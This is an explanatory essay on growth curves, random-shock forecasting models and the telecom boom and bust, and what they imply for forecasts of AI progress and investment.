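# Growth Curves and Boom-and-Bust Cycles in Technology, and What They Predict for AI

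## What is measured and what the two questions ask

Technological forecasting means estimating how capable, cheap or widespread a technology will be at a later date. Forecasters rely mostly on two kinds of evidence. Some fit a curve to a record of past improvement, such as the falling price of solar panels or the rising number of transistors on a chip, and extend the curve. Others look to precedents such as railways and the internet, which each drew large investments during a boom that ended in heavy losses for many investors. People who write about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) use both, often in the same argument.

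The first question is whether technology improves at a slowing, steady or accelerating pace over the long run. The second is whether past booms and busts help predict what comes next. A bust is a large fall in share prices, investment or funding after a boom, whether or not the technology becomes less capable.

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose by 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026, compared with 6 points a year for models without step-by-step "reasoning". On 25 November, CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reported that the Philadelphia index of chip makers' shares was more than 43 per cent below its June record. The chip index was still up 32 per cent for the year on 4 December, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia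 sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), so it had risen very steeply before it fell.

### Four quantities

"Growth" in these arguments can refer to at least four things, and a forecast means little until it names one of them:

- technical performance, meaning what a technology can do or what a given amount of it costs (computations per second, the price of a watt of solar capacity, a score on a test);
- adoption, meaning how many people or firms use the technology, and how heavily;
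- economic output, meaning the value of the goods and services that an economy produces, in total or per worker;
- money, meaning investment in the technology, funding for research on it and the share prices of the companies that sell it.

Even within technical performance, the choice of measure can change the answer. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses the unit costs of 53 technologies, because these data exist and allow comparison between very different products. Among the three that generate electricity, the inflation-adjusted price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times more expensive. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. But the coal figure covers only fuel, and the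 cost of building a coal plant dropped considerably after the early twentieth century. The solar figure covers only the panel, and the cost of the rest of an installation has not fallen as fast.

A test score in per cent cannot pass 100, so its graph must flatten near the top even if the systems being tested keep improving. On an index such as Epoch AI's, the zero point is set by convention, so progress can be meaningfully measured in points per year but not as percentage growth.

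Adoption tends to lag behind performance. In *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, a talk on the telecom crash, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko dismissed the idea that the internet had sped everything up and said that new technologies still took about a decade to spread widely. Output can lag further. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) says that railways and the internet had a limited effect on overall productivity at first and a sizeable one in the end, since people often needed longer than expected to develop the skills and products that made use of them. Output figures can also mislead, because the building of data centres and chip factories counts towards gross domestic product in the year of building, before anyone has gained anything from the machines. EconoFact attributes a significant share of recent American growth to that construction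 and to AI software, which is evidence of spending more than of usefulness.

Investment can overshoot in two ways. In a financial bubble, investors hoping for rising prices push shares far above any reasonable estimate of their value. In the real economy, firms race to build a network and end up with more capacity than anyone needs yet. EconoFact notes that the two usually go together.

### Internet traffic and telecom shares after 2000

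American telecommunications is a clear case of these quantities moving in opposite directions. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the boom to 1997 and the start of a dramatic bust to 2000. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) attributes the crash to investors discovering that the transmission capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded the traffic.

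Odlyzko estimates that traffic on the US internet backbones, the main long-distance links, quadrupled in the two years after the bust began, from 20,000–35,000 terabytes in December 2000 to 80,000–140,000 in December 2002. In a 2003 paper, he wrote that traffic had come close to doubling each year since 1997 and was still growing at near that rate. The figures in his talk show that improvements in sending many wavelengths of light down one fibre multiplied transmission capacity by 100 between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. He concluded that the technology had met the challenge of business plans that ignored real demand. Cheap capacity helped people who wanted to send data but hurt shareholders in the companies that sold it.

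A single case shows that the quantities can diverge, but not that they usually do. They are also linked, because money pays for the laboratories and factories behind the next improvement, and a long shortage of it can slow later gains in performance.

Shares in many AI companies would fall in each of three scenarios EconoFact gives for the end of the AI boom, so an observer could not tell from share prices alone which was under way. In the first, which EconoFact calls dashed expectations, the technology pays off in certain sectors but does little for productivity or profits overall, at least for some years. In the second, a profitability bust, the users of AI gain but the firms that built it don't earn enough to repay their investment. In the third, a shakeout, a few companies win, many fail and the boom continues.

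### Growth rate, doubling time and the logarithmic scale

The growth rate of a quantity is its change over a period, divided by its level at the start. Traffic that goes from 10,000 to 20,000 terabytes in a year has grown by 100 per cent. If the rate stays constant, the growth is exponential and the quantity always takes the same time to double. For a yearly growth rate *g*, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), where ln is the natural logarithm. A rate of 7 per cent gives a doubling in about ten years. A rate of about 40 per cent gives one every two years, the pace Gordon Moore of Intel predicted for the number of transistors on a chip. The same arithmetic works for decline. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980, and at that rate it halves roughly every six and a half years.

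Odlyzko's backbone estimates make a convenient example of how an exponential looks on paper.

| December of | Estimated traffic (terabytes per month) | Rise in the low estimate over the year | Logarithm (base 10) of the low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | – | 3.40 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 2,500 | 3.70 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 5,000 | 4.00 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 10,000 | 4.30 |
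| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 20,000 | 4.60 |
| 2002 | 80,000–140,000 | 40,000 | 4.90 |

On an ordinary scale, equal distances stand for equal amounts. The line through these points stays close to the floor and then shoots up, and the last year alone takes half the height of the graph. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 2,500 to 5,000 is as tall as the step from 40,000 to 80,000. The heights are those in the last column. They go up by 0.30 every year, and the points lie on a straight line. (The neatness owes something to rounding: Odlyzko gave ranges, with the high end 60 to 75 per cent above the low.)

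If *x*(*t*) = *x*(0) · (1 + *g*)^*t*, then log *x*(*t*) = log *x*(0) + *t* · log(1 + *g*), which is a straight line with slope log(1 + *g*). A curve that bends upwards on a logarithmic scale therefore has a rising growth rate, and one that bends downwards has a falling growth rate, even if the quantity still gains more in absolute terms each year than the year before.

Because growth compounds, a modest error in the doubling time becomes an enormous error in the level. In September 2000 Kevin Boyne, the chief operating officer of the network company UUNET, claimed that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years. That would be twenty doublings, or growth by a factor of about a million. Odlyzko estimates that traffic grew by a factor of roughly 1,200 to 2,150 between December 1994 and December 2000, a period one year longer. Odlyzko also estimates that it grew by a factor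 of about 90 in the first two of those years, so something near the claimed rate did hold for a while. The mistake was to keep applying that rate after growth had slowed to one doubling a year.

A growth rate measured for one quantity also does not carry over to a larger quantity that contains it. According to the figures Odlyzko gives for the end of 1997, internet data took up 10 per cent of the bandwidth of American long-distance networks and grew by 100 per cent a year. Private lines and other business data services took up 45 per cent and grew by 40 per cent, while voice calls took up the remaining 45 per cent and grew by 10 per cent. At those rates, internet data would grow sixteenfold in four years but the total only about fourfold, which is roughly how much Odlyzko says demand actually grew by the end of 2001. He counted two fundamental mistakes behind the crash, which were believing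 the internet's supposed growth rate and applying that rate to the entire network.

### Trend, shock and cycle

A trend is the direction and pace a series maintains over a long period. A shock is an unforeseen push away from the expected path. A cycle is a rise and fall that some mechanism causes to recur, regularly enough to help predict the next one.

Network traffic can contain a trend, a cycle and shocks all at once. The yearly doubling was a trend. The rise in an office building's traffic during working hours and its drop at night form a cycle, because the pattern repeats each day for the same reason. A cut cable is a shock whose effect fades, since traffic on that line stops only until someone repairs it. File-sharing programs such as Napster, which let people swap music over the internet, were a shock with a lasting effect, because people kept transferring large files after Napster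 was gone.

A series can rise and fall a few times, for reasons no one has identified, without being cyclical. For example, Farmer and Lafond report that the price of coal is consistent with a random walk without drift, meaning a series that takes a random step each year and has no preferred direction. The peaks and troughs of such a series can look like cycles on a graph, but the date of one peak doesn't help predict the next. Anyone who calls a boom and bust a cycle therefore needs to explain what brings the boom back, and roughly when.

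Trends can also change. Farmer and Lafond found several clear breaks in their cost data, but these were not large or common enough to make forecasting pointless.

### Shape and chance

A stochastic model includes random shocks, so it predicts a range of outcomes with probabilities. Anyone can add shocks to an exponential or a parabolic curve, so "stochastic" does not describe a curve's shape and is not an alternative to either term. In parabolic growth, a quantity increases in proportion to the square of time, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

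Farmer and Lafond's treatment of exponential cost decline shows how this works. Write *y* for the logarithm of a technology's cost and μ for its average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. One way to add chance is

*y*(*t*) = *y*(0) + μ*t* + *e*(*t*),

where *e*(*t*) is a fresh random shock each year that leaves later years alone. Another is

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*),

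where each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so that every shock *n*(*t*) stays in the series for good. With the shocks at zero, both equations reduce to the same exponential. With shocks they lead to different forecasts. Suppose a shortage pushes the price of a panel 20 per cent above its expected path this year. On the first equation a forecaster who knows the trend leaves the prediction for five years ahead where it was. On the second, the forecaster raises it by 20 per cent, and the margin of error widens the further ahead the forecast reaches, even for someone who knows μ exactly.

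A forecaster therefore has to answer two separate questions, one about the shape of the typical path and one about the size and persistence of the scatter around it. The scatter makes the shape harder to find. Many of Farmer and Lafond's cost records have only 15 or 20 points, and over so short a span random shocks can make a steady growth rate look like a rising or falling one. Farmer and Lafond used an exponential, but they cite studies of computing over long periods that found faster-than-exponential improvement, and they suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of about fifty years or less.

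## Parabolic, exponential and hyperbolic growth

The exponential belongs to a larger family of curves. Suppose that the speed at which a quantity *x* grows depends only on how large it already is:

d*x*/d*t* = *a* · *x*^*p*

The positive constant *a* scales how fast *x* grows. The exponent *p* determines the shape of the curve and expresses how much past gains help to produce the next one. With *p* = 0 they don't help, so *x* gains the same amount every year and its graph is a straight line. With *p* = 1/2, *x* has to quadruple before the yearly gain doubles, and the graph is a parabola. With *p* = 1, the gain is proportional to the level, which is exponential growth. With any *p* above 1, the curve is a hyperbola and would reach infinity at a finite date.

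Ord (2026) starts from this equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* to ask how fast AI could improve if AI systems did the research on their successors. He doubts that anyone who works with such models expects growth to actually become infinite. A hyperbola can still describe a stretch of history well, just as an exponential can describe the early part of an S-curve, before it levels off.

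### Doubling times and a worked example

For every *p* except 1, the solution is

*x*(*t*)^(1−*p*) = *x*(0)^(1−*p*) + (1 − *p*) · *a* · *t*

so some power of *x* always moves in a straight line. For the parabola it is the square root. For the hyperbola with *p* = 2 it is the reciprocal, 1/*x*, which falls steadily and hits zero on the date when *x* would become infinite. (For *p* = 1 the logarithm takes the place of the power.)

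The time *x* takes to double is therefore proportional to *x*^(1−*p*), so each doubling takes 2^(1−*p*) times as long as the one before. This ratio is about 1.41 for *p* = 1/2, 1 for *p* = 1 and 0.5 for *p* = 2. In the table below, *x* starts at 1 and *a* is 0.1, so all four curves start growing at 10 per cent a year.

| | Line (*p* = 0) | Parabola (*p* = 1/2) | Exponential (*p* = 1) | Hyperbola (*p* = 2) |
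|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 years | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| After 5 years | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| After 10 years | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| Length of the first three doublings (years) | 10, 20, 40 | 8.3, 11.7, 16.6 | 6.9, 6.9, 6.9 | 5, 2.5, 1.25 |

The parabola here is (1 + 0.05*t*)². It would have been zero 20 years before *t* = 0, and it is proportional to the square of the time since then.

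After two years the parabola, the exponential and the hyperbola are within about 3 per cent of one another, and an ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. A real forecaster has a harder task, because *a* is unknown. Suppose the record starts at 1 and reaches 1.56 after five years. All three curves can pass through both points if each has its own *a*, and after two and a half years they stand at 1.27, 1.25 and 1.22 respectively. A forecaster in year 5 would have to choose between them without the later data that would tell them apart. By year 10 they stand at 2.25, 2.44 and 3.57, and the hyperbola becomes infinite just before year 14.

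Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, estimate how long it takes to tell growth curves apart when a quantity grows by 2 per cent a year and is measured with an error of 1 per cent. A straight line and an exponential take about ten years to differ by two standard errors, even if the initial growth rate is known exactly. For a parabola and an exponential, the same calculation gives about 13 years.

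The type of growth is easier to identify in a long record. *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017) recommends plotting the reciprocal of the data and checking whether it falls in a straight line. This test works only for *p* = 2 and needs a wide enough range of data. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) objects to quoting a doubling time for anything except an exponential, and gives the example of a hyperbola whose doubling time is 540 years at the year 1000. For *p* = 2 the doubling time is always half the time left before the curve becomes infinite, so a century later it would be 490 years. A single doubling time is therefore a poor summary of such a curve, but listing successive doubling times is about the simplest way to identify the type of curve.

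### What people mean by "parabolic"

In the chemistry of self-copying molecules, "parabolic growth" normally has its strict sense of growth with the square of time. A strand of RNA can act as a template for a new strand, but without enzymes the copy tends to stay stuck to the template. Pairs form at a rate proportional to the square of the number of free strands, since two have to meet, and separate at a rate proportional to the number of pairs. When these processes balance and most strands are in pairs, the number of free strands is proportional to the square root of the total. Only free strands make copies, so the growth rate is also proportional to the square root of the total, which means *p* = 1/2.

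*Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold* gives the exponent for parabolic growth as equal or close to 0.5. Each type's growth rate falls as it becomes common, so fast copiers don't crowd out slower ones as they would under exponential growth. In the paper's simulations, the vast majority of types survived together if the population was large and the differences in copying speed were small.

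A log-parabola is a curve whose logarithm is a parabola in time:

log *x* = *c*₀ + *c*₁*t* + *c*₂*t*²

The growth rate is the slope of the logarithm, *c*₁ + 2*c*₂*t*. If *c*₂ is positive, the growth rate rises steadily and growth is superexponential, though *x* stays finite at every date. If *c*₂ is negative, the growth rate falls steadily from positive to negative, so *x* peaks at *t* = −*c*₁/(2*c*₂) and then falls as fast as it rose.

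Anyone who fits a log-parabola to a slowing series therefore gets a forecast of decline, even if the data show no sign of one. The parabola in the table above never stops rising, but a log-parabola through its values at years 0, 5 and 10 peaks at 4.3 around year 30 and is back at 1 by about year 60. The parabola itself reaches 6.25 in year 30 and 16 in year 60. The log-parabola fits the ten years of data closely, and its later fall comes entirely from the choice of formula.

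The same warning applies to a parabola that opens downwards, like the path of a thrown ball, which people sometimes have in mind when they call a boom and bust parabolic. It describes a rise and fall that has already happened, but anyone who uses it to forecast is assuming that the fall will come.

Traders say a price has "gone parabolic" when it climbs more and more steeply. They usually mean something closer to superexponential growth, and rarely growth with the square of time, which would have a falling percentage growth rate. According to the Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust*, such curves are not rare in markets and usually occur in bubbles, in which buyers follow other buyers.

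### Productivity and slower-than-exponential growth

The main evidence for slower-than-exponential growth comes from total factor productivity (TFP). The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* describes TFP as a technology multiplier that makes capital and labour more productive. Economists infer TFP growth by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour growth from output growth.

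Growth theorists have assumed since the 1950s that TFP grows exponentially. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, compared this assumption with linear growth, using American data from 1947 and data for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019. He fitted both curves to American TFP from 1947 to 1983, where they look equally good, and used each to forecast 1984 to 2019. The straight line stayed close to actual TFP, whereas the exponential overshot. With TFP set to 1 in 1947, the linear increase is about 0.0245 a year, which gives 1.88 in 1983 and 2.76 in 2019. An exponential through the 1947 and 1983 values would have reached 3.54 by 2019.

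On this reading, American productivity growth has slowed mostly because the yearly gain stayed the same while the level of productivity more than doubled. As a percentage of that level, the gain fell from about 2.5 per cent to about 1 per cent.

Philippon then repeated the forecasts year by year, updating the estimated trend as new data came in. For the United States since 1890, the typical error ten years ahead was 8.6 per cent of average TFP with the additive model and 10.7 per cent with the exponential. Twenty years ahead, the errors were 14.5 and 20.9 per cent. Over the full period, the additive model did better in all 23 countries, and the exponential's average errors were 30 to 60 per cent larger. This is good evidence for the additive model, because fitting past data more closely does not by itself make forecasts more accurate.

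When TFP grows linearly, living standards grow faster than linearly, because firms also add machinery and buildings as productivity rises. In Philippon's model, output per hour eventually grows in proportion to TFP raised to the power 1/(1 − α), where α is the share of income that goes to capital. He sets α at 0.3, so output per hour follows time to the power of about 1.4. This corresponds to *p* = 0.3 in the growth family, between a line and a parabola. Incomes rise by more each year, but the percentage growth rate drifts towards zero. Philippon also shows that a quadratic fits American output per head since 1890 slightly better than an exponential does, but he gives this result no weight because both curves were fitted to all the data.

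TFP follows a straight line only within eras. American TFP growth has one clear break around 1930, after which the yearly gain more than tripled. For earlier centuries, Philippon built a rough proxy from British output per head, using assumptions he calls heroic. He found that growth began between 1650 and 1700 and that the yearly gain roughly quadrupled around 1830. He links the breaks to general purpose technologies, which are inventions such as electric power that change work in most of the economy. In his combined model, the yearly gain is constant except that each year it has a 0.5 to 1 per cent chance of resetting to a new value proportional to the TFP level at that time. Over several centuries, a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can look exponential or faster.

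If AI turns out to be the next such technology, a forecast that extends the present line would miss the change in slope. Philippon estimates that someone tracking British data would not have noticed the 1830 break until about 1850.

The shape of the American series also depends on how TFP is measured. The series is a straight line when TFP includes the gains from a better-educated workforce. When education is excluded, the yearly increases shrink somewhat over time. Philippon accepts that growth could slow if the twentieth century's educational advances cannot be repeated.

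Philippon is a co-author of the 2026 follow-up by Jones and colleagues, so it is not an independent check, but it makes the test more demanding by letting the exponential model's growth rate drift over time. Jones and colleagues began with a 90 per cent probability on the exponential model and updated it as each forecast could be compared with the outcome. The probability hardly moved until about the 1970s, partly because growth before the First World War was too slow to distinguish the models and partly because the break around 1930 looked like acceleration. It then shifted almost completely to the additive model. Data from Korea and Taiwan also fit the additive model better, despite their reputation for miraculous growth. Ireland is an exception, and China, which had a break around 1980, is ambiguous.

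Jones and colleagues reject a strong upward bend but say they could not rule out a weaker one with their data. Their results are therefore consistent with a value of *p* somewhat above 0. The abstract of a later version of *Is Growth Additive?* makes the narrower claim that American TFP growth is "conditionally additive".

### Information technology and faster-than-exponential growth

Evidence from computing points the other way. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examined six measures of performance: how much information a given volume can store, how fast a line can carry it, how fast a machine can calculate, and each of these per dollar. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century, when the technology was punch cards and mechanical calculators. The data include only record-setting machines, so they trace the best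 performance available at each date.

They fitted the same family of growth curves in different notation. They estimated the power, λ, to which performance must be raised for it to follow a straight line over time. This λ equals 1 − *p*, so a value of zero would have meant exponential growth. In all six cases λ was below zero by more than chance would explain, which means that *p* was above 1 and doubling times were shrinking. Their method allowed for the tendency of a series that is above its trend one year to be above it the next, which can make simpler tests misleading.

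This does not establish that computing follows a hyperbola. Nagy and colleagues also fitted a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and a broken exponential, which joins two exponentials with different growth rates. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the broken exponential did better than the hyperbola in five of the six cases, and the double exponential did worse than the hyperbola in four. The differences were too small to rank the three curves. The curves were close together over the years with data but diverged widely when extended. The margins of error on the dates at which the hyperbolas would become infinite were too wide for the dates to be useful.

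Historical evidence makes a break in the growth rate plausible. *What Next?*, a list of research goals for information technology, says that computing power per dollar doubled every seven years between 1890 and 1960, before transistors took over, and every 2.3 years with discrete electronics between 1955 and 1985. Nagy and colleagues cite the economist William Nordhaus, who found a major break around the Second World War. But they distrust the broken exponential as a forecasting tool, because a curve that allows one change in the growth rate gives no reason to think there won't be another.

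Their evidence is weaker than Philippon's in one respect, because they judged the curves on the same data they had used to fit them, and they say themselves that such fits are unreliable. They can reject only a single exponential for the whole period, and an exponential does well over shorter spans. Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors* describes later work by Farmer, Jessika Trancik and others, who found that across many industries an exponential in time predicted costs over a few decades almost as well as Wright's law. Wright's law ties the fall in cost to the total number of units ever made.

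The two findings are compatible. Record computing speed measures the performance of one kind of machine, while TFP is an average over the whole economy, including hospitals, farms and schools, most of which improved far more slowly than chips. Which curve fits can also depend on the time span, since some researchers have fitted hyperbolas to world output over much longer periods.

### What sets the exponent

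Two forces pull on *p*. New knowledge can make further discoveries easier, and a richer or better-equipped society can put more effort into research. Against this, the easy discoveries tend to come first. A common way to write it down comes from the economist Charles Jones:

d*A*/d*t* = δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (not the λ of Nagy and colleagues) is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as *A* rises.

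With a fixed number of researchers, *p* is 1 − β, so any positive β makes growth slower than exponential. Jones and colleagues interpret their results to mean that 1 − β is close to zero for the economy as a whole, so a discovery adds to productivity without making the next one easier.

Philippon defends the additive model with an example. A better microscope may lead to new molecules, and those to better medicine, but the chain ends there. Growth would be exponential only if the molecules also helped build better microscopes, which then led to more new molecules, and so on. He also calculates that if the American productivity boom of the 1930s had come two decades earlier, output per hour today would be twice as high under the exponential model and about 15 per cent higher under the additive one. He finds the smaller figure far more believable, but that is an appeal to intuition, and a defender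 of the exponential model could accept the larger one.

The best-known evidence for a positive β is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They estimate that American research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort in that time to keep growth constant (quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth*, 2023). According to Philippon, they also found that the steady doubling of transistor counts on computer chips may have come to require 18 times as much research effort as in the 1970s.

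Alexey Guzey and others replied that this verdict depends on measuring progress in percentages. Over forty years of doubling every two years, the number of transistors added per year grows about a millionfold, far more than the 18-fold increase in effort. Philippon has some sympathy for the objection and concludes that Moore's law is probably better than linear and worse than exponential. He also admits that additive growth does not necessarily resolve the puzzle. If research effort has multiplied while the yearly gain in TFP has stayed flat, each unit of effort still yields less than it did.

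In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) use evidence from firms to dispute the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. They found that patents per unit of research input have been rising, and that firms whose patenting grows faster also see faster growth in labour productivity. That relationship has stayed fairly steady, but the part of productivity growth that patenting does not account for has declined. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since a firm can split one invention into several filings. Still, the result suggests that some of the slowdown arises between invention and use, rather than from a shortage of ideas.

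Feedback changes the sum by making *L* depend on *A*. In the case that Ord examines, AI systems do the research, and *A* is their efficiency, meaning how much research labour they supply from a given amount of computing. With the computing held fixed, *L* is proportional to *A*, and the exponent becomes

*p* = 1 + λ − β

Growth is then hyperbolic if λ/β is greater than 1, meaning that extra researchers help more than the growing difficulty of ideas hurts. For the economy as a whole, the Foundation for American Innovation takes an estimate of 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues, which is far below 1. At that ratio, a lasting doubling of research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 per cent. The ratio for AI research could be quite different.

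Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in a 2023 paper on explosive growth that investment could also make growth hyperbolic. Suppose machines can replace workers in both production and research, so that output pays for more machines, which produce more output. If doubling all these inputs at a given level of technology multiplies output by 2^α, then better technology adds 0.32 to the exponent, and growth is hyperbolic once α exceeds 0.68. The Foundation for American Innovation answers that the 0.32 would fall towards zero as the number of AI researchers grew, and that people's limited time to consume would hold output back. It cites Philippon's result and expects AI to make the productivity line steeper, with a temporary burst of faster growth on the way.

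Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a different reason for delay. A computer can invert a matrix quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Slow tasks like that hold up the rest, so growth doesn't accelerate until machines can do the vast majority of tasks.

Even *p* above 1 would not guarantee a date at which the curve becomes infinite. Ord points out that the equation treats feedback as continuous, whereas real improvement comes in rounds, because someone has to design, build and test each new system before it can help with the next. He takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, then half a year, and the total never exceeds four years. This follows the *p* = 2 curve, but only if the time each round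 takes can keep shrinking towards zero.

If each round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit into any finite period, so *x* stays finite however large the gain per round. Growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, adding *x*² in every round of fixed length gives a double exponential. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that a round of AI research could become arbitrarily short, so he treats this intermediate kind of growth as the default form of any superexponential speed-up.

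## Growth with random shocks

Shocks to exponential growth can fade or last, and the difference matters most after a bad year. Suppose an economy normally grows by 2 per cent a year, and a recession leaves output 5 per cent below its usual path. If the shock fades, output grows faster than usual until it catches up with that path, and after five years it is 16 per cent above its recession level. If the shock lasts, output grows at its usual 2 per cent, so after five years it is only 10 per cent above its recession level, and it stays 5 per cent below the old path unless later shocks are favourable.

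Statisticians call the model with catch-up trend-stationary and the model without it a random walk with drift, here in the logarithm of output. After an unusually good year, the trend-stationary model predicts weak growth as output returns to its fixed trend, while the random walk predicts average growth from the higher level.

### The dispute over economic output

The dispute goes back to *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series* (Nelson and Plosser, 1982). Economists had usually drawn a trend line through a series and treated the deviations from it as the business cycle. According to a 1991 review by Campbell and Perron, Nelson and Plosser tested 14 series and could not rule out a random walk for most of them. If those series were random walks, much of what economists had called the business cycle was movement in the trend itself.

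Later tests did not all agree on whether shocks last. DeLong and Summers (1988), in *On the Existence and Interpretation of the "Unit Root" in U.S. Gnp*, used revised estimates of American output per head over about a century. (A series has a unit root if each year's level carries over in full into the next, as in a random walk.) They rejected the random walk in favour of a fixed trend over the full period. They also found little sign of lasting shocks before the Second World War, whereas studies of more recent decades had found strong signs of them. *Trend, Cycles and Chance*, a review of Rainer Metz's book on the subject, reports his conclusion that most of the later literature supported lasting shocks.

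The two models are hard to tell apart in tests because their predictions can be almost the same. If an economy closes a tenth of the gap to its trend every year, nearly 60 per cent of a shock remains after five years. A few decades of data contain too few large shocks to distinguish such a slow return from no return.

### Forecasting 53 technologies from the past

Records of technology costs are even shorter, and Farmer and Lafond considered most of theirs much too short for such tests, so they compared forecasts instead. The random walk with drift was more accurate on average than a fixed exponential trend, especially a few years ahead. Both models are versions of what Farmer and Lafond call Moore's law, the rule that a technology's cost falls exponentially with time, at a rate that differs between technologies.

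Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by more than chance would explain. The list includes transistors, solar modules, beer, milk and many industrial chemicals. Average improvement ranged from about 1 per cent a year for carbon black, a pigment, to more than 50 per cent for DNA sequencing. The faster improvers also had larger shocks, which Farmer and Lafond had not expected and could only guess at the reasons for.

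They used a test called hindcasting. For each technology, they picked a past year and used only the previous six years of costs to forecast every later year for which they had data, up to 20 years ahead. They then moved forward a year and repeated the process, producing 6,391 forecasts in all. Six years is a very short record, chosen to maximize the number of forecasts rather than their quality.

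To pool such different technologies, they needed to know how large the errors ought to be. Let *K* be the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost, *m* the number of past changes used to estimate the average change, and τ the number of years ahead. The expected squared error is

*K*² · (τ + τ²/*m*)

The first term comes from the τ future shocks, each of which adds *K*² to the variance. The second comes from estimating the true average change from only *m* past changes. That estimate has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and its error repeats every year, so over τ years it adds τ²*K*²/*m* to the variance of the forecast. Uncertainty about the trend therefore matters more than future shocks when the forecast covers more years than the data (τ > *m*).

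In this simple form the formula was too optimistic. It has to be multiplied by a correction for estimating *K* from so few years, but even then the actual squared errors were about twice what it predicted. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change:

*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − 1) = μ + *v*(*t*) + θ · *v*(*t* − 1)

Here *y* is the log cost, μ is the average change and *v*(*t*) is the new shock. When θ is positive, a year of unusually fast improvement tends to be followed by another. Some of this pattern may be an artefact, because averaging prices over a calendar year makes neighbouring changes look alike. At long horizons, a θ of 0.63 makes the expected squared forecast error about 1.9 times as large as it would be if the yearly changes were uncorrelated.

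Farmer and Lafond divided each forecast error by the size the model predicted using that value. If the model is right, errors for beer one year ahead and transistors 20 years ahead should then follow the same bell-shaped curve, a Student's t distribution. The pooled errors followed it closely. In simulations where the model was true by construction, deviations at least as large as the real ones appeared in 16 to 21 per cent of cases, depending on how the deviation was measured. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead showed some bias, with actual progress a little slower than predicted. Longer records reduced the errors by roughly the amount expected if each technology's average rate of progress stays the same over time.

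The success is partly built in, because they chose θ = 0.63 to match the forecast errors. When they estimated θ from the individual cost series, the average was about 0.25, which fails the test. They suspect that θ varies between technologies. The width of their forecast ranges therefore comes more from fitting past errors than from theory. Still, one adjustable number could easily have failed to fit all 20 horizons at once.

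### A worked forecast

Suppose someone has 16 past yearly changes in a technology's performance per dollar. The average change in the logarithm is 0.20, which is growth of about 22 per cent a year, and *K* is also 0.20. For eight years ahead the formula gives a spread of

0.20 · √(8 + 64/16) = 0.69

The median forecast is e^1.6, or about 5 times today's level. The 68 per cent range, one standard deviation either side of the median, is about 2.5 to 10 times today's level.

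| Years ahead | τ (future shocks) | τ²/*m* (unknown trend) | Spread of the logarithm | Median multiple | 68 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 1.2 | 1.0–1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.45 | 2.2 | 1.4–3.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 2.5–9.9 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 | 1.13 | 25 | 7.9–76 |

With shocks that carry over as strongly as in Farmer and Lafond's data, the eight-year range widens to about 2 to 12.

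The range would be far narrower if yearly changes of the same size came from a fixed trend with a new shock each year. Each change would then be the difference between two separate shocks, so a single shock would have a standard deviation of only 0.14. If today's level is on the trend, the eight-year range is about 4.1 to 6.0 times today's level, even after allowing for error in the estimated slope. The choice of model therefore affects this forecast more than any plausible adjustment to the growth rate.

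Declines are common in the random walk. The yearly change has an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so growth turns negative when the shock is more than one standard deviation below average. That has a probability of 16 per cent in any year. The chance of at least one decline in eight years is about 75 per cent, even though the model has no cycle.

### The solar forecast and what happened

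Farmer and Lafond used their method to forecast the price of solar panels. They started from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt and used 33 yearly price changes, with an average of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15. They expected the price to keep falling by roughly 10 per cent a year, but gave a probability of about 5 per cent that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. They also imagined a rival technology that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and was not improving. They gave solar an even chance of undercutting it by about 2024.

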